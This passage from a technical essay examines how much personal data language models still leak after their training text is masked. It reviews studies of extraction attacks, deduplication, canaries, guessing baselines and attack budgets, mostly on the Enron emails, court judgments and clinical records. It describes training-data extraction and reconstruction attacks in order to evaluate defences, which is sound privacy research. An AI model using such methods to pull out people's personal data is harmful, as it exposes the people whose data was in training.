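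On a logarithmic curve, the remaining leakage depends heavily on how extractable text is after only one or two copies. The figure of 19 per cent comes from a curve on which a single copy can be extracted. If f(k) is proportional to log k, a single copy is never extractable, and the figure falls to about 7 per cent. Carlini and colleagues found that their models, with at most 6 billion parameters, rarely memorised text that occurred once, which favours the lower figure. They also expected much larger models to memorise many passages with only a handful of copies, which would raise the figure.

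Curves for whole passages may not apply to identifiers. Most of the words in a fifty-token passage are ones any model can predict. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, Zhang, Shang and Li (2026) compared models with reference models that had less exposure to the same texts, to find where in a passage the extra exposure improved prediction. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, a tenth of the token positions accounted for between 30 and 89 per cent of the improvement. In a sentence that gives someone's phone number, the improvement would be mostly in the digits. An identifier consists almost entirely of unpredictable tokens, so a model may need more copies to learn it than to learn an ordinary sentence of the same length.

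Lukas and colleagues did study identifiers, and they found that twice the mentions meant about twice the leakage, which seems to support the linear curve. They fine-tuned, or further trained, several GPT-2 models on court judgments, company emails and reviews of health care providers, then counted the identifiers in about four million tokens of output from each model. They suggest that Kandpal's curve may be steeper because Kandpal's models were trained from scratch instead of fine-tuned, or because the strings were arbitrary text.

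The chance of extracting an address isn't proportional to its number of mentions, however, even if its frequency in the attacker's sample is. If an address with twenty mentions appears three times on average in the sample, it has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once. If masking leaves one mention, the average drops to 0.15 appearances, but the chance of at least one is still 14 per cent. Averaged over the binomial distribution of missed mentions, about 14 per cent of the leakage remains, nearly three times the 5 per cent expected if leakage were proportional to mentions.

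If an identifier mentioned twenty times survives good masking, it usually has one to three copies left. The evidence on extraction is weakest in this range. Furukawa and Oprea grouped the invented cities, email addresses and birth dates in their fine-tuning data by number of copies, all below ten, and found no consistent rise in extraction as copies increased. They point out that earlier studies covered up to about 100 copies, pooled all types of identifier, and counted every extracted identifier, whether or not the attacker could link it to a specific person.

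If names are both more frequent than phone numbers and easier to extract, a curve that pools the two will rise with the number of mentions even if repetition has no effect. On the other hand, Furukawa and Oprea's model went through its training data five times, so it processed even a single mention five times. That could make the difference between one copy and two harder to see.

The best way to separate the effect of repetition from the effect of the text itself is to plant records in the training data and choose the number of copies at random. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) planted invented biographies containing a birthplace, a birth date, a university, an email address and a long random ID code. They inserted each biography 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times into a training text of 100 or 500 billion tokens. They first removed web pages that overlapped with the planted text,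 so they knew the true number of copies.

With the smaller training text and a model of 8 billion parameters, sixteen copies were enough for attackers who already knew most of the biography to extract one missing detail nearly every time. Attackers who knew only the name did much worse. Masking can therefore remove many copies beyond the sixteenth with almost no effect on a well-informed attacker's success. At a recall of 0.95, an identifier with 256 mentions keeps about thirteen, so masking probably wouldn't protect it much.

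A single copy of a biography in the training text seems to affect a model only weakly. Wei and colleagues also tested how well a model's predictions reveal whether a biography was in its training text. For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best test ranked a biography with one copy above an absent one 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The figure was 69 per cent with four copies, 90 per cent with sixteen, and practically 100 per cent with 64. Recognising a biography is easier than extracting a detail from it, so details from single-copy biographies can probably only rarely be extracted from this model.

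Besides the number of copies, the size of the training text and the timing of the data also matter. The same biographies were memorized less strongly in the larger training text. Texts inserted only during the first quarter of training had faded from the final model, while those inserted in the last quarter were easier to extract than usual. A company that fine-tunes a finished model on its own email archive adds its personal data at the end, so an identifier missed in those emails may be more exposed than one on a web page used early in training.

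Overall, these results fit an S-shaped curve best. A single copy is rarely extractable, the risk rises steeply over perhaps the first ten or twenty copies, and then it levels off. The steep rise starts at fewer copies for larger models and better-informed attackers. Masking at a fixed recall therefore helps moderately repeated identifiers much more than very frequent ones. The five-copy threshold is a crude version of this curve. With that threshold, independent misses and a recall of 0.95, masking leaves 0.3 per cent of the leakage for identifiers with twenty mentions, but more than 99 per cent for those with 256. Recall by mention thus understates the reduction in leakage for the first group and greatly overstates it for the second.

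### Removing duplicates before or after masking

If masking protects very frequent identifiers so little, it makes sense to reduce the repetition as well. Deduplication keeps one copy of repeated text in a corpus and removes the rest. Kandpal and colleagues compared two models of 1.5 billion parameters, one trained on C4, a large web collection, and the other on a version of C4 without exact repeats of fifty tokens or more. In a million samples from each, the first model reproduced about 1.4 million different 400-character strings from its training text. The second reproduced about 68,000, a twentieth as many.

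Carlini and colleagues tested models trained on the same two versions of C4. Exact deduplication reduced the share memorised from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent among passages that had fewer than 35 copies in the original collection, but made no difference for those with more than about 100. They suspect that every method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text misses some repeats. If a passage has hundreds of copies, enough can remain for a model to memorise it even after most are removed. The same can happen with an identifier when a detector misses a small share of its mentions.

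Exact deduplication also works on passages, so it removes copies of an identifier only when the text around it repeats too. Varrow's signature is about thirty tokens long, which is too short for a fifty-token rule. If her emails repeat only the signature, all forty copies stay. If a standard legal notice follows the signature each time, the repeated text is long enough and one copy remains. If forty colleagues mention her address in their own sentences, exact deduplication removes none of the mentions.

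Some developers also remove near-duplicates, documents that match almost completely. This catches a notice reposted with a new date, but not forty separate sentences about one person. Those sentences may even make the person's data easier to extract than identical copies would. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on reworded versions of each biography. When there were many copies, attackers who knew only a person's name extracted more from this model than from the one trained on identical copies. The model had apparently learned facts about the person, not just a fixed string of words.

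The binomial model implies that the order of masking and deduplication can matter a great deal, though this is not an experimental result. Suppose a passage containing an address appears in twenty documents, and assume again that the detector's misses are independent. If the developer deduplicates first, one copy remains and the detector misses the address 5 per cent of the time. If the developer masks first, at least one unmasked copy remains in 64 per cent of cases. Deduplication then reduces the unmasked copies to one but cannot remove that last copy as a duplicate of the masked ones, because their text differs. The address is therefore about thirteen times as likely to reach the model as when the developer deduplicates first.

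On the logarithmic curve, about 1 per cent of the original leakage remains if the developer deduplicates before masking, compared with 15 per cent if the developer masks before deduplicating and 19 per cent with masking alone. The order makes no difference if the detector either catches all twenty copies or misses them all. This is likely when whole documents are identical, since the detector has the same context each time, but less likely when a passage recurs in different contexts.

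Masking before deduplication has one advantage, since it can turn near-duplicates into exact ones. Suppose a company sent 1,000 copies of a form letter that differ only in the customer's name. If the detector finds 950 of the names and replaces them with the same placeholder, those 950 letters become identical and deduplication reduces them to one, which saves training time. But the 50 letters with missed names all remain, so those customers are no better protected, and 50 of the remaining 51 letters contain a name. A recall of 0.95 on the original letters would no longer describe the text that the model trains on. Deduplicating first is safer for privacy, and a second deduplication pass after masking can still remove the redundant letters.

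### Identifiers that occur once

For identifiers with a single mention, whether from the start or after deduplication, the curve no longer matters, only which identifiers the detector misses. Let n be the number of identifiers of each type, r the detector's recall on that type, and e the share that an attack would extract without masking. Then, adding over all types,

leakage reduction = sum of (n × r × e) ÷ sum of (n × e)

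This is extractability-weighted recall, an average in which each type counts in proportion to the leakage it would cause without masking. Take 900 email addresses, of which the detector finds 99 per cent, and 100 locations, of which it finds 62 per cent, as Presidio did in Furukawa and Oprea's conversations. Overall recall is 0.953. The extraction rates below are invented, to illustrate two possible attacks:

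| | Email addresses | Locations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers missed | 9 of 900 | 38 of 100 | 47 of 1,000 |
| First attack, extraction rate | 5% | 1% | – |
| Expected extractions without masking | 45 | 1 | 46 |
| Expected extractions with masking | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| Second attack, extraction rate | 1% | 20% | – |
| Expected extractions without masking | 9 | 20 | 29 |
| Expected extractions with masking | 0.09 | 7.6 | 7.69 |

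Leakage falls by 98 per cent against the first attack and 73 per cent against the second. Using the recall of 0.953 to predict these reductions would underestimate the first and greatly overestimate the second.

Real extraction rates also differ widely by type. In the largest model that Subramani and colleagues tested, the rate was about 20 per cent for email addresses, 14 per cent for IP addresses and 3 to 5 per cent for phone numbers. They estimate that the Pile contains about 12.6 million email addresses, 4.4 million IP addresses and 300,000 phone numbers. If these rates held across the whole collection, email addresses would account for about 80 per cent of the expected leakage and phone numbers for less than half of 1 per cent. Missing every phone number would then add less to the expected leakage than missing one email address in a hundred.

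That calculation is rough because the rate for phone numbers is based on only six completions among 142 numbers, and the totals include identifiers that occur more than once. A low share of the total leakage also doesn't help someone whose phone number leaks. The weights in the calculation also change from model to model. The smallest model in the study completed 2 per cent of the email addresses and 5 per cent of the IP addresses, which reverses the order of the two types, although these figures also come from only a few completions.

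The number of guesses can also change which type of data fine-tuning exposes more. Furukawa and Oprea measured how much fine-tuning increased an attacker's success over that of the original model. In their medical conversations, an attacker with the masked record and five guesses gained 6.7 percentage points on email addresses and 2.4 on cities. With fifty guesses, the gains were 11.8 points for email addresses and 14.6 for cities. There are far fewer plausible cities than email addresses, so extra guesses help more with cities.

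Suppose a corpus contained equal numbers of email addresses and cities, and Presidio found all the email addresses but only 62 per cent of the cities. Recall would be 0.81 regardless of the number of guesses, but these weights would give a leakage reduction of about 90 per cent against five guesses and 79 per cent against fifty.

Extraction also depends on what the attacker already knows. In the models of Wei and colleagues, attackers could reconstruct email addresses with every kind of prompt. They could reconstruct the random ID codes when they supplied the whole preceding biography, but not the name alone. A detector that often misses ID codes would therefore look safe in a test with names alone and much less safe in a test with fuller prompts.

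The formula also assumes that, within each type, the identifiers a detector misses are as extractable as those it finds. This may be too optimistic for names, because detectors tend to miss unusual names, which could also be easier to extract than average.

Most of these rates come from attacks that give the model the start of a training passage or a sentence to finish. Chatbot users usually ask questions instead. *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data* (2026) cites evidence that word-for-word memorisation does not necessarily predict what people can extract by asking, so weights based on one kind of attack may be wrong for the other.

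## How can leakage after masking be measured?

Evaluators have to attack a model to measure how often it outputs identifiers that the detector missed. The measured rate depends on what the attacker knows, which identifiers the evaluator looks for, and whether lucky guesses count as leaks.

### Three attacks on the same models

Lukas and colleagues describe three attacks as games that differ in how much the attacker knows. In each game, the attacker can send the model any text and see the probability of every possible next token, but cannot see the model's weights.

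In the extraction game, the attacker knows nothing about the individual records. To attack the model trained on the archive of Ilse Varrow's employer, the attacker would let it generate text freely and collect the names and addresses in the output. The score is the share of all identifiers in the training data that the attacker collects.

In the reconstruction game, the attacker has a training sentence with the identifiers blanked out, such as "Please send the tide tables to ____ before Friday", and tries to fill one blank. In the inference game, the attacker also has a list of candidates and knows that one is right. Both games apply to an attacker who has obtained the masked training text.

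Lukas and colleagues played these games against their GPT-2 models, fine-tuned on judgments, emails and health care reviews. They trained some models on the original text and others on text in which two taggers, Flair and Presidio's, had marked 21 types of data for masking. They also trained models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record can change the model.

In the extraction test, each model wrote 15,000 texts of 256 tokens from an empty prompt. To reconstruct a masked name, the attacker first fills the other blanks in the sentence with a public model's guesses, then has the target model write 64 continuations from the words before the name's blank and collects the names in them. Finally, the attacker tries each name in the blank and chooses the one that makes the whole sentence most probable. This last step uses the words after the blank, which an older attack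 ignored. On the court judgments, the older attack filled 6 per cent of the blanks correctly and the new one 18 per cent.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters) on people's names in the court judgments. The last row gives the result of a separate test of how well an attacker can tell training sentences from unseen ones, where a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

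| Attack | No defence | Differential privacy (epsilon 8) | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction: names recovered | 23% | 3% | 0% |
| Reconstruction: blanks filled correctly | 18% | 1% | 0% |
| Inference: right choice among 100 names | 70% | 8% | 1% |
| Recognising training sentences | 0.96 | 0.5 | 0.82 |

Masking seems to work perfectly against the first three attacks. Even the 1 per cent in the inference game is what an attacker would get by picking one of the 100 names at random.

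### Why masking scored zero

Lukas and colleagues used the same taggers to mask the text and to count the leaks. If the taggers don't recognise "Varrow" as a surname, the name stays in the training text but is missing from the list of names to look for. If the model then writes "Varrow" during the attack, the taggers will probably miss it again, and the leak won't be counted.

The taggers found 16,133 different names in the court judgments used for training. If that was 90 per cent of the true number, they missed about 1,800. If the missed names leaked at the same 23 per cent rate as names in the undefended model, an attacker could extract about 400 of them from the masked model, and the table would still show 0 per cent. The score would be much the same for taggers that missed half the names. Because it hardly depends on recall, it can't be used to test whether recall limits the protection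 that masking can give.

It could catch only names that the taggers recognised in one sentence and overlooked in another, because those names would be both on the list and in the masked text. The result of 0 per cent suggests that such names rarely leaked, but it does not measure leakage of names the taggers never recognise.

The last row of the table shows that, even after masking, an attacker comparing a training sentence with an unseen one could pick out the training sentence 82 per cent of the time. The masked model had evidently memorised a good deal about its training sentences, which included any names the taggers missed. This doesn't prove that an attacker could extract those names.

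Lukas and colleagues write that their results are a lower bound on leakage because the taggers make errors. They cite tests by Pilán and colleagues on similar judgments, in which a tagger trained on hand-labelled examples found 84 to 93 per cent of the identifiers and one without that training found 77 per cent. Lukas and colleagues conclude that masking cannot fully prevent leakage, which is reasonable, but they base this on the taggers' known errors rather than on any leak they observed from a masked model.

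### Lists that don't depend on the detector

The remedy is to search for identifiers that are known, independently of the detector, to be in the text. For example, the developer can invent identifiers, insert them into the raw text before masking, and run the detector as usual. After training, a plain text search of the model's output shows which ones leaked, so scoring requires no tagger.

Researchers call such planted strings canaries. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that can detect memorisation of a canary even when the model never outputs it. The evaluator ranks a list of possible values by the probability the model assigns to each, then notes the position of the true one. If a planted code ranks third among a million equally plausible codes, the model has almost certainly stored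 something about it. This method is useful after masking, when outright extractions may be too rare to count.

Planted identifiers are only informative if they are as hard to detect as real ones, and invented ones tend to be easier. If a developer plants a thousand neatly formatted phone numbers, the detector may catch every one, leaving none in the training text. The developer can avoid this by planting some identifiers after the detector has run. These stay in the text, as real misses do, so trying to extract them from the trained model gives a direct estimate of q, the extraction rate for missed identifiers.

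The other way is to label real identifiers by hand. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, did this for 2,553 German pathology reports, with medical professionals checking the labels. For 26,306 hospital discharge summaries, they combined rules, a language model and manual checks. The second method takes less labor, but if the checkers look mainly at what the software marked, they will miss some of the identifiers it missed. Using a second detector to compile the list has a similar weakness, since both detectors may well miss the same unusual surname.

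Lukas and colleagues considered using the court judgments that Pilán and colleagues had labelled by hand, but these cover only 1,268 of about 11,500 cases, too little text to train a useful model with differential privacy. A developer who only wants to test masking doesn't need labels for the whole corpus. The model can train on all the text while the evaluator looks only for identifiers from the labelled part.

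Even then, an evaluator may learn little from a small labelled sample. If annotators label 1,000 identifiers and the detector has a recall of 0.95, only 50 of them remain in the training text. If those leak at a rate of 2 per cent, the evaluator should expect one leak. There would be about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none, so the evaluator could not conclude from seeing none that the missed identifiers are safe.

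### Separating leaks from guesses

Counting guesses as leaks causes the opposite error, making masking look less effective than it is. Suppose an attack recovers 100 of 1,000 email addresses from a model trained on the raw text, 60 from memory and 40 by guessing from the owners' names. Masking with a recall of 0.95 might leave three of the memorised addresses extractable, but the attack can still recover the other 40 by guessing. The leakage reduction then appears to be 0.57, whereas it is 0.95 when guesses are excluded.

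The study of 32 languages by Luo and colleagues introduced a measure of how much of the expected identifier already appears in the prompt. The measure removes capitals, spaces and punctuation from both, finds the longest run of characters they share, and divides its length by the length of the identifier. For email addresses, it scores the part before the @ sign and the domain separately, leaves out endings such as ".com", and averages the two scores, weighted by length.

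For the prompt "Ilse Varrow, harbour pilot, Skerrow", the address ilse.varrow@postmole.example would have an overlap of 0.61, because the prompt contains the whole name before the @. Varrow's real address, which contains "quillback73", would have an overlap of only 0.16. If a model completes the real address, guessing is a much less likely explanation.

Luo and colleagues applied this measure to the multilingual mGPT models, which had trained on a public web collection. They gave each model the 100 tokens before an email address or phone number and checked whether it wrote the right one. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, completed 1.08 per cent of the addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers:

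| Average overlap with the prompt | Completed correctly | Not completed |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Phone numbers | 0.85 | 0.18 |

Among email addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate was close to zero. Many of the correct phone numbers came right after a nearly identical number, such as a fax number that differed in the last digit or two.

At each level of overlap between an address and its owner's name, the model completed addresses that were not in its training data about as often as those that were. If training on an address hardly improves the model's chance of producing it, there is little memorisation. This comparison is more convincing evidence of guessing than a high overlap alone, since the model could have memorised an address that also resembles its owner's name.

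This result may not hold for a company that fine-tunes a model on its own emails. Luo and colleagues studied only pretraining, the long first stage of training, and text that a model is trained on last tends to be easier to extract.

For fine-tuned models, the obvious baseline is the same model before fine-tuning. Lukas and colleagues had the public GPT-2 write about 13 million tokens and ignored every name that appeared in them when measuring leakage. This excludes celebrities, but also private people who share a celebrity's name. They give the example of an Ohio resident called Jim Carrey, whose embezzlement conviction would not count as a leak.

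Correct completions after fine-tuning can look like a serious privacy failure even when the model completed nearly as many names before fine-tuning. Szep and colleagues tested a small Llama model on invented financial documents and found that it completed 3,601 names correctly after fine-tuning, compared with a baseline of 3,402 before. The baseline was probably so high because the documents reuse stock names such as "John Doe".

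A model that has never seen the company's text is still an imperfect baseline. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) fine-tuned a model on 10,000 Enron emails and had it fill in blanked-out email addresses. It got 40.5 per cent right, compared with 1.4 per cent before fine-tuning, and they conclude that it was recalling real training strings, not guessing. Most of the increase may well be memorisation, but fine-tuning also teaches a model how the company forms its addresses, so it could guess an employee's address without ever having seen it.

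A better baseline for masking is a model trained on the same text with every listed identifier removed. This model learns the company's address format but none of the listed addresses, so any it gets right are guesses. Training another model takes a lot of compute. An option that takes less is to invent twice as many identifiers as needed, plant a random half in the training text, and attack both halves. The success rate on the unplanted half is the guessing rate.

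### How many attempts the attacker gets

Researchers often give the model one attempt per target and use greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next token. This test can miss a memorised string because of a single wrong token. Hayes and colleagues describe a model that had to produce the next fifty tokens of a passage. It got the first 36 right but ranked the correct 37th token second, so greedy decoding chose the wrong token and never returned to the correct text. When the model instead sampled each token from the forty most likely, in proportion to their probabilities, it had a 16.2 per cent chance of producing the whole continuation correctly.

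If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

With s = 0.162, an attacker has a better than 90 per cent chance of extracting the identifier at least once in fourteen attempts. The evaluator can calculate s without making those attempts, by running the model once and multiplying the probabilities it gives to each correct token. This makes it practical to test a model trained on masked data for identifiers that would appear only once in a million attempts.

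Hayes and colleagues applied this method to passages from the Enron emails and to Pythia models, which had trained on those emails. For the model with 2.8 billion parameters, greedy decoding extracted 1.3 per cent of the passages, but up to 9 per cent were extractable with enough attempts. For the model with 12 billion parameters, the figures were 3 and 16 per cent. More attempts also allow a model to guess more passages it has not memorised, though few at this length. Within 500,000 attempts, the smaller model had at least a 90 per cent chance of producing each of 4.4 per cent of the training passages, compared with 0.3 per cent of passages from emails it had never seen. Email addresses are much shorter than fifty tokens and easier to guess, so they need a separate baseline.

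The budget can change which of two models looks safer. A Pythia model with 1 billion parameters leaked more than GPT-Neo, a similar model with 1.3 billion, under greedy decoding, but less under random sampling, regardless of the number of attempts. A comparison between a masked and an unmasked model could be just as misleading if it used only one attempt, so it is best to measure the leakage reduction with several budgets.

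More attempts also leave the attacker with more wrong answers to sort through. In the extraction game on court judgments, about half of the names in the undefended model's first 500,000 tokens were real names from the training data. By four million tokens, the attacker had found more real names, but only 30 per cent of the names collected were real. At the prices Lukas and colleagues quote, $0.40 to $60 per million tokens, the whole attack would have cost only $1.60 to $240.

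### What the attacker types

The prompt and the definition of success can matter even more than the budget. Szep and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on the discharge summaries and attacked it in several ways. They also attacked the original model, which had never seen the summaries:

| Attack | Correct names before fine-tuning | Correct names after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
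| Fifty preceding tokens, greedy decoding | 1 | 1 |
| The same, 32 random attempts | 82 | 71 |
| Any name in the dataset counts as correct | 1,940 | 1,604 |
| The same, with an instruction to recover training text | 45,637 | 46,186 |

The right-hand column shows one name for the plain prompt and 46,186 for the instruction. Szep and colleagues say that the plain prompt should be regarded as a lower bound on memorisation. But most of the 46,186 must be common names that the model would have written anyway, because the original model produced almost as many in response to the same instruction. The instruction made the model write more names, and many of them matched because thousands of names counted as correct.

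The text on either side of an identifier also affects leakage, and how much an attacker can use it depends on the type of model. Most language models generate text from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the words on both sides of each blank.

The first tests of diffusion models gave them only the text before an identifier. Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, trained a diffusion model and a left-to-right model of the same size on the same data, then fine-tuned both on Enron emails. They counted an email address as extractable if an attacker had at least an even chance of recovering it in 10,000 attempts. Of 3,000 addresses, 16 were extractable from the diffusion model and 213 from the left-to-right model. A larger diffusion model leaked nine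 addresses when it filled all the blanks in one step and 179 when it filled them one token at a time.

Wang and Asokan argue that prompts of this kind understate the risk, because an attacker who has a masked copy of the training text knows the words on both sides of each blank. Their diffusion model recovered 16.3 per cent of the email addresses from the preceding text alone and 40.5 per cent from the text on both sides. A left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9 per cent from the preceding text alone. It recovered about 50 per cent when the attacker used the method of Lukas and colleagues, which samples several candidates and uses the following text to choose among them.

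Both studies trained their models on unmasked emails, so the rates they report don't measure leakage after masking. But the same attack works on a masked corpus wherever the detector missed a mention of an address that it masked elsewhere. A developer who plans to publish the masked text, or who might have to hand it over in a court case, should therefore test the model against an attacker who already has that text.

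## What could still be extracted from models trained on masked text?

Attackers can still extract personal data from models trained on masked text. In the most detailed test, on the Enron emails, they recovered the addresses of about a third of their targets after masking, compared with 60 per cent without it. It is hard to tell how many of those addresses leaked because the detector missed them, since an attacker can also guess an address or recover one that the model learned before fine-tuning.

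### Email addresses in the Enron test

In *PII-Scope*, Nakka, Frikha and colleagues (2024) attacked two versions of LLaMA-7B, a Meta language model with about 7 billion parameters. Li, Hong and colleagues (2024) had fine-tuned both on the Enron emails for *LLM-PBE*, one on the original text and the other on text masked with Flair's tagger. Each version went through its training text ten times.

The targets were 308 people from outside Enron whose addresses occur in the emails. An older list had 3,333 such people, but 45 per cent of them shared just thirty domains, so an attacker who knew one address at a company could often work out others there. Nakka and colleagues therefore chose people who each had a different domain. They took the addresses from the original emails, so a leaked address counts whether or not Flair would have recognised it.

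The attackers differ in what they put in the prompt. The best-informed attackers use up to 150 tokens of the text that came before the target's address. Others know only the target's name and type something like "The email address of Ilse Varrow is". They can improve this prompt by starting it with text that came before somebody else's address, which makes it look more like the training emails. An attacker with access to the model's weights can also train a soft prompt, a series of numbers that takes the place of words, on 64 known pairs of names and addresses.

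The table compares one attempt per person with several hundred. The figures for one attempt are those of the most successful single prompt.

| What the attacker uses | One attempt, without and with masking | Leakage reduction | Many attempts, without and with masking | Leakage reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own preceding text (256 attempts) | 37.7%, 15.2% | 60% | 60.4%, 34.4% | 43% |
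| Name only (256 attempts) | 10.7%, 3.5% | 67% | 30.2%, 17.2% | 43% |
| Name and soft prompt (164 attempts) | 27.3%, 5.5% | 80% | 47.4%, 22.4% | 53% |
| Name and other people's preceding text (768 attempts) | 13.6%, 5.8% | 57% | 44.1%, 31.2% | 29% |

Masking helped against every attack, but less as the number of attempts rose. Using the target's own preceding text, the attacker recovered 47 of the 308 addresses from the masked model in one attempt and 106 in 256 attempts. With so few people, each measured reduction could be off by ten percentage points or more, but the direction was the same in all four attacks.

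### Why masking helps less against a persistent attacker

Masking reduces leakage less when an attacker makes many attempts, partly because even a rare output is likely to appear eventually. If masking cuts the share of attempts that produce an address from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, the chance that the address appears at least once falls by 80 per cent for a single attempt but by only about 8 per cent for 256.

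Placeholders may also make masking look more effective when the attacker has only one attempt. A model trained on masked text learns to write the placeholder where an identifier would normally go. Furukawa and Oprea found that this made their fine-tuned models less useful. After they masked the training data with Presidio, the models more often left placeholders in answers that should have included details the user had supplied. If the placeholder is the most probable continuation and the real address is second, greedy decoding writes the placeholder and the attack fails, but repeated random sampling will eventually produce the address.

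Finally, more attempts allow more lucky guesses, which succeed against both models and so make masking look less effective.

### What Flair masked

Comparing these reductions with detection recall requires knowing how many of the addresses Flair found. Li and colleagues chose Flair because it is popular. In describing the masking, they do not list the types of data masked or report Flair's recall.

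Flair's standard English taggers have no category for email addresses. The smaller one labels people, places, organisations and other names, and the larger one adds dates, amounts of money and similar items. The tagger may still have caught many email addresses by accident, since an address often contains the name of a person or a company.

Flair may therefore have left most of the addresses in the text, and extraction may have fallen for another reason. Suppose it masked the name in Varrow's signature but not the email address. The training text would then contain a placeholder, her job, her town, her phone number and "quillback73@postmole.example". An attacker who typed her real name would be using words that never came before the address in the masked text, so the attack would be less successful even though the address was still there.

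If this is what happened, the masked model may be more exposed than the table suggests. An attacker who had the masked emails could put their placeholders in the prompt to match the training text exactly. Nakka and colleagues did not test this. They also did not measure recall, so the 43 per cent reduction in leakage cannot be compared with r. The Enron test therefore shows that masking can leave a great deal of leakage, but not whether recall sets a ceiling on the reduction.

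### Guessing and earlier training

The test also lacks a control, which would be the original LLaMA-7B attacked before any fine-tuning on the emails. Nakka and colleagues did run the same attacks on Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size, without fine-tuning it. The numbers of attempts are the same as before.

| What the attacker uses | LLaMA, original emails | LLaMA, masked emails | Pythia, no fine-tuning |
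|---|---|---|---|
| Target's own preceding text | 60.4% | 34.4% | 35.7% |
| Name only | 30.2% | 17.2% | 10.1% |
| Name and soft prompt | 47.4% | 22.4% | 21.8% |
| Name and other people's preceding text | 44.1% | 31.2% | 28.5% |

In three of the four attacks, LLaMA fine-tuned on the masked emails leaked about as much as a model that had not been fine-tuned on the emails. The Enron emails are a small part of the Pile, on which Pythia was pretrained, so Pythia's figures reflect both guessing and memorisation from pretraining. LLaMA's pretraining data may also have included copies of the emails, because they are easy to find online.

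LLaMA's score before fine-tuning makes a large difference to how well masking seems to work. If it would have been the same as Pythia's, then in the last row fine-tuning on the original emails would have added 15.6 percentage points and fine-tuning on the masked emails 2.7. Masking would have prevented 83 per cent of the leakage that fine-tuning caused, rather than 29 per cent. In the first row, it would have prevented all of it. If LLaMA had started near zero, the lower figures would be right.

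Fine-tuning may not always add leakage. When Szep and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the text that came before patients' names in hospital records, the model completed 13 names correctly before fine-tuning on those records and 8 afterwards.

The share of the remainder that is guesswork depends on the number of attempts. Nakka and colleagues note that the part of an email address before the @ sign usually follows one of a few patterns, so an attacker who can work out the domain needs only a few tries. Phone numbers can't be guessed this way. Pythia produced the right email address from a name alone for 10.1 per cent of people within 256 attempts, but the right phone number for only 0.7 per cent. The two lists contain different people, and email addresses may also be easier to memorise, but guessing probably explains part of the gap.

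In other control tests, models rarely guessed correctly. Li and colleagues invented addresses in Enron's format, and most of the Pythia models they tested completed none of them. In a test by Wang and Asokan, a diffusion model given the preceding text reproduced 1.95 per cent of the addresses in its training emails and 0.12 per cent of those in other emails. For phone numbers, the figures were 1.75 and 0.05 per cent.

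Guessing therefore probably explains little of the 15.2 per cent that the best-informed attacker recovered from the masked LLaMA in one attempt, but it could explain much more of what attackers recovered in hundreds of attempts. Repeating the test on phone numbers would help settle this, but Nakka and colleagues attacked the masked model only for email addresses.

### A second test on court judgments

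Li and colleagues tested masking on the European court judgments that Lukas and colleagues had used. They fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on the judgments for four passes, gave it the text before each identifier, and checked whether it wrote the identifier next. The model produced 24.2 per cent of the identifiers when trained on unmasked text and 4.0 per cent when trained on masked text, an 83 per cent reduction. Lukas and colleagues had measured 0 per cent after masking, using the same taggers to mask the text and to count the leaks.

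The remaining 4 per cent may not come from missed identifiers. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, on identifiers that occur only once, Llama-2 7B completed 2.6 per cent of the places, 0.8 per cent of the names and 0.3 per cent of the dates before any fine-tuning on the judgments. In a third test, the chat version completed about 13 per cent of the identifiers, also without fine-tuning. The lists and prompts differ between tests, so none of these figures is an exact baseline, but 4 per cent is within their range.

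The 13 per cent figure also fits the idea that models trained on masked text learn to write placeholders. An ordinary model often continues a judgment with a plausible date or country, and is sometimes right by chance. A model that writes a placeholder instead makes fewer lucky guesses as well as fewer real leaks. Subtracting an ordinary model's lucky guesses from a masked model's score could therefore give a negative number. This is another reason to compare the masked model with one trained on text where every listed identifier has been replaced by a placeholder.

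### Clinical models

Hospitals have a strong reason to mask text before training, and some have measured their detectors' recall. In *End-to-end pseudonymization of fine-tuned clinical BERT models*, Vakili, Henriksson and Dalianis (2024) studied two models trained on about 2.8 billion words of Swedish health records. One was trained on the original records and the other on a version in which software had replaced identifiers with invented ones. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on original and masked data for five medical tasks, such as assigning diagnosis codes.

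For the second step they had two detectors, which they tested on hand-labelled records:

| Type | Recall, first detector | Recall, second detector |
|---|---|---|
| First names | 97% | 100% |
| Last names | 96% | 98% |
| Locations | 89% | 100% |
| Full dates | 87% | 90% |
| Phone numbers | 93% | 81% |
| Health care units | 89% | 85% |
| Organisations | 29% | 71% |

These figures may not hold for the text that the detectors masked. In one set of 6,062 discharge summaries, the first detector marked 3,365 health care units and the second marked 12,654. If the second detector was as precise there as in the test (94 per cent), the first found fewer than a third of the units, despite its measured recall of 89 per cent. The software also could not replace the names of organisations, so these stayed in the text even when a detector found them.

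Even a detector with high recall leaves many identifiers in a collection as large as the one used for pretraining. Vakili and colleagues cite an estimate that identifiers make up about 1.57 per cent of such records. At that rate, 2.8 billion words would include about 44 million words of identifiers, and a detector that missed 3 per cent of them would leave more than a million in the text.

Nobody knows how many of the missed identifiers the model would output, because Vakili and colleagues measured its usefulness and did not try to extract anything. They found no significant loss of performance when they masked both the pretraining and fine-tuning data. They describe the identifiers left in the text as an upper bound on the risk from the types the detector covers, and say the model is unlikely to memorise them all. They also warn that recall doesn't show whether the missed identifiers are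 unusually easy to memorise.

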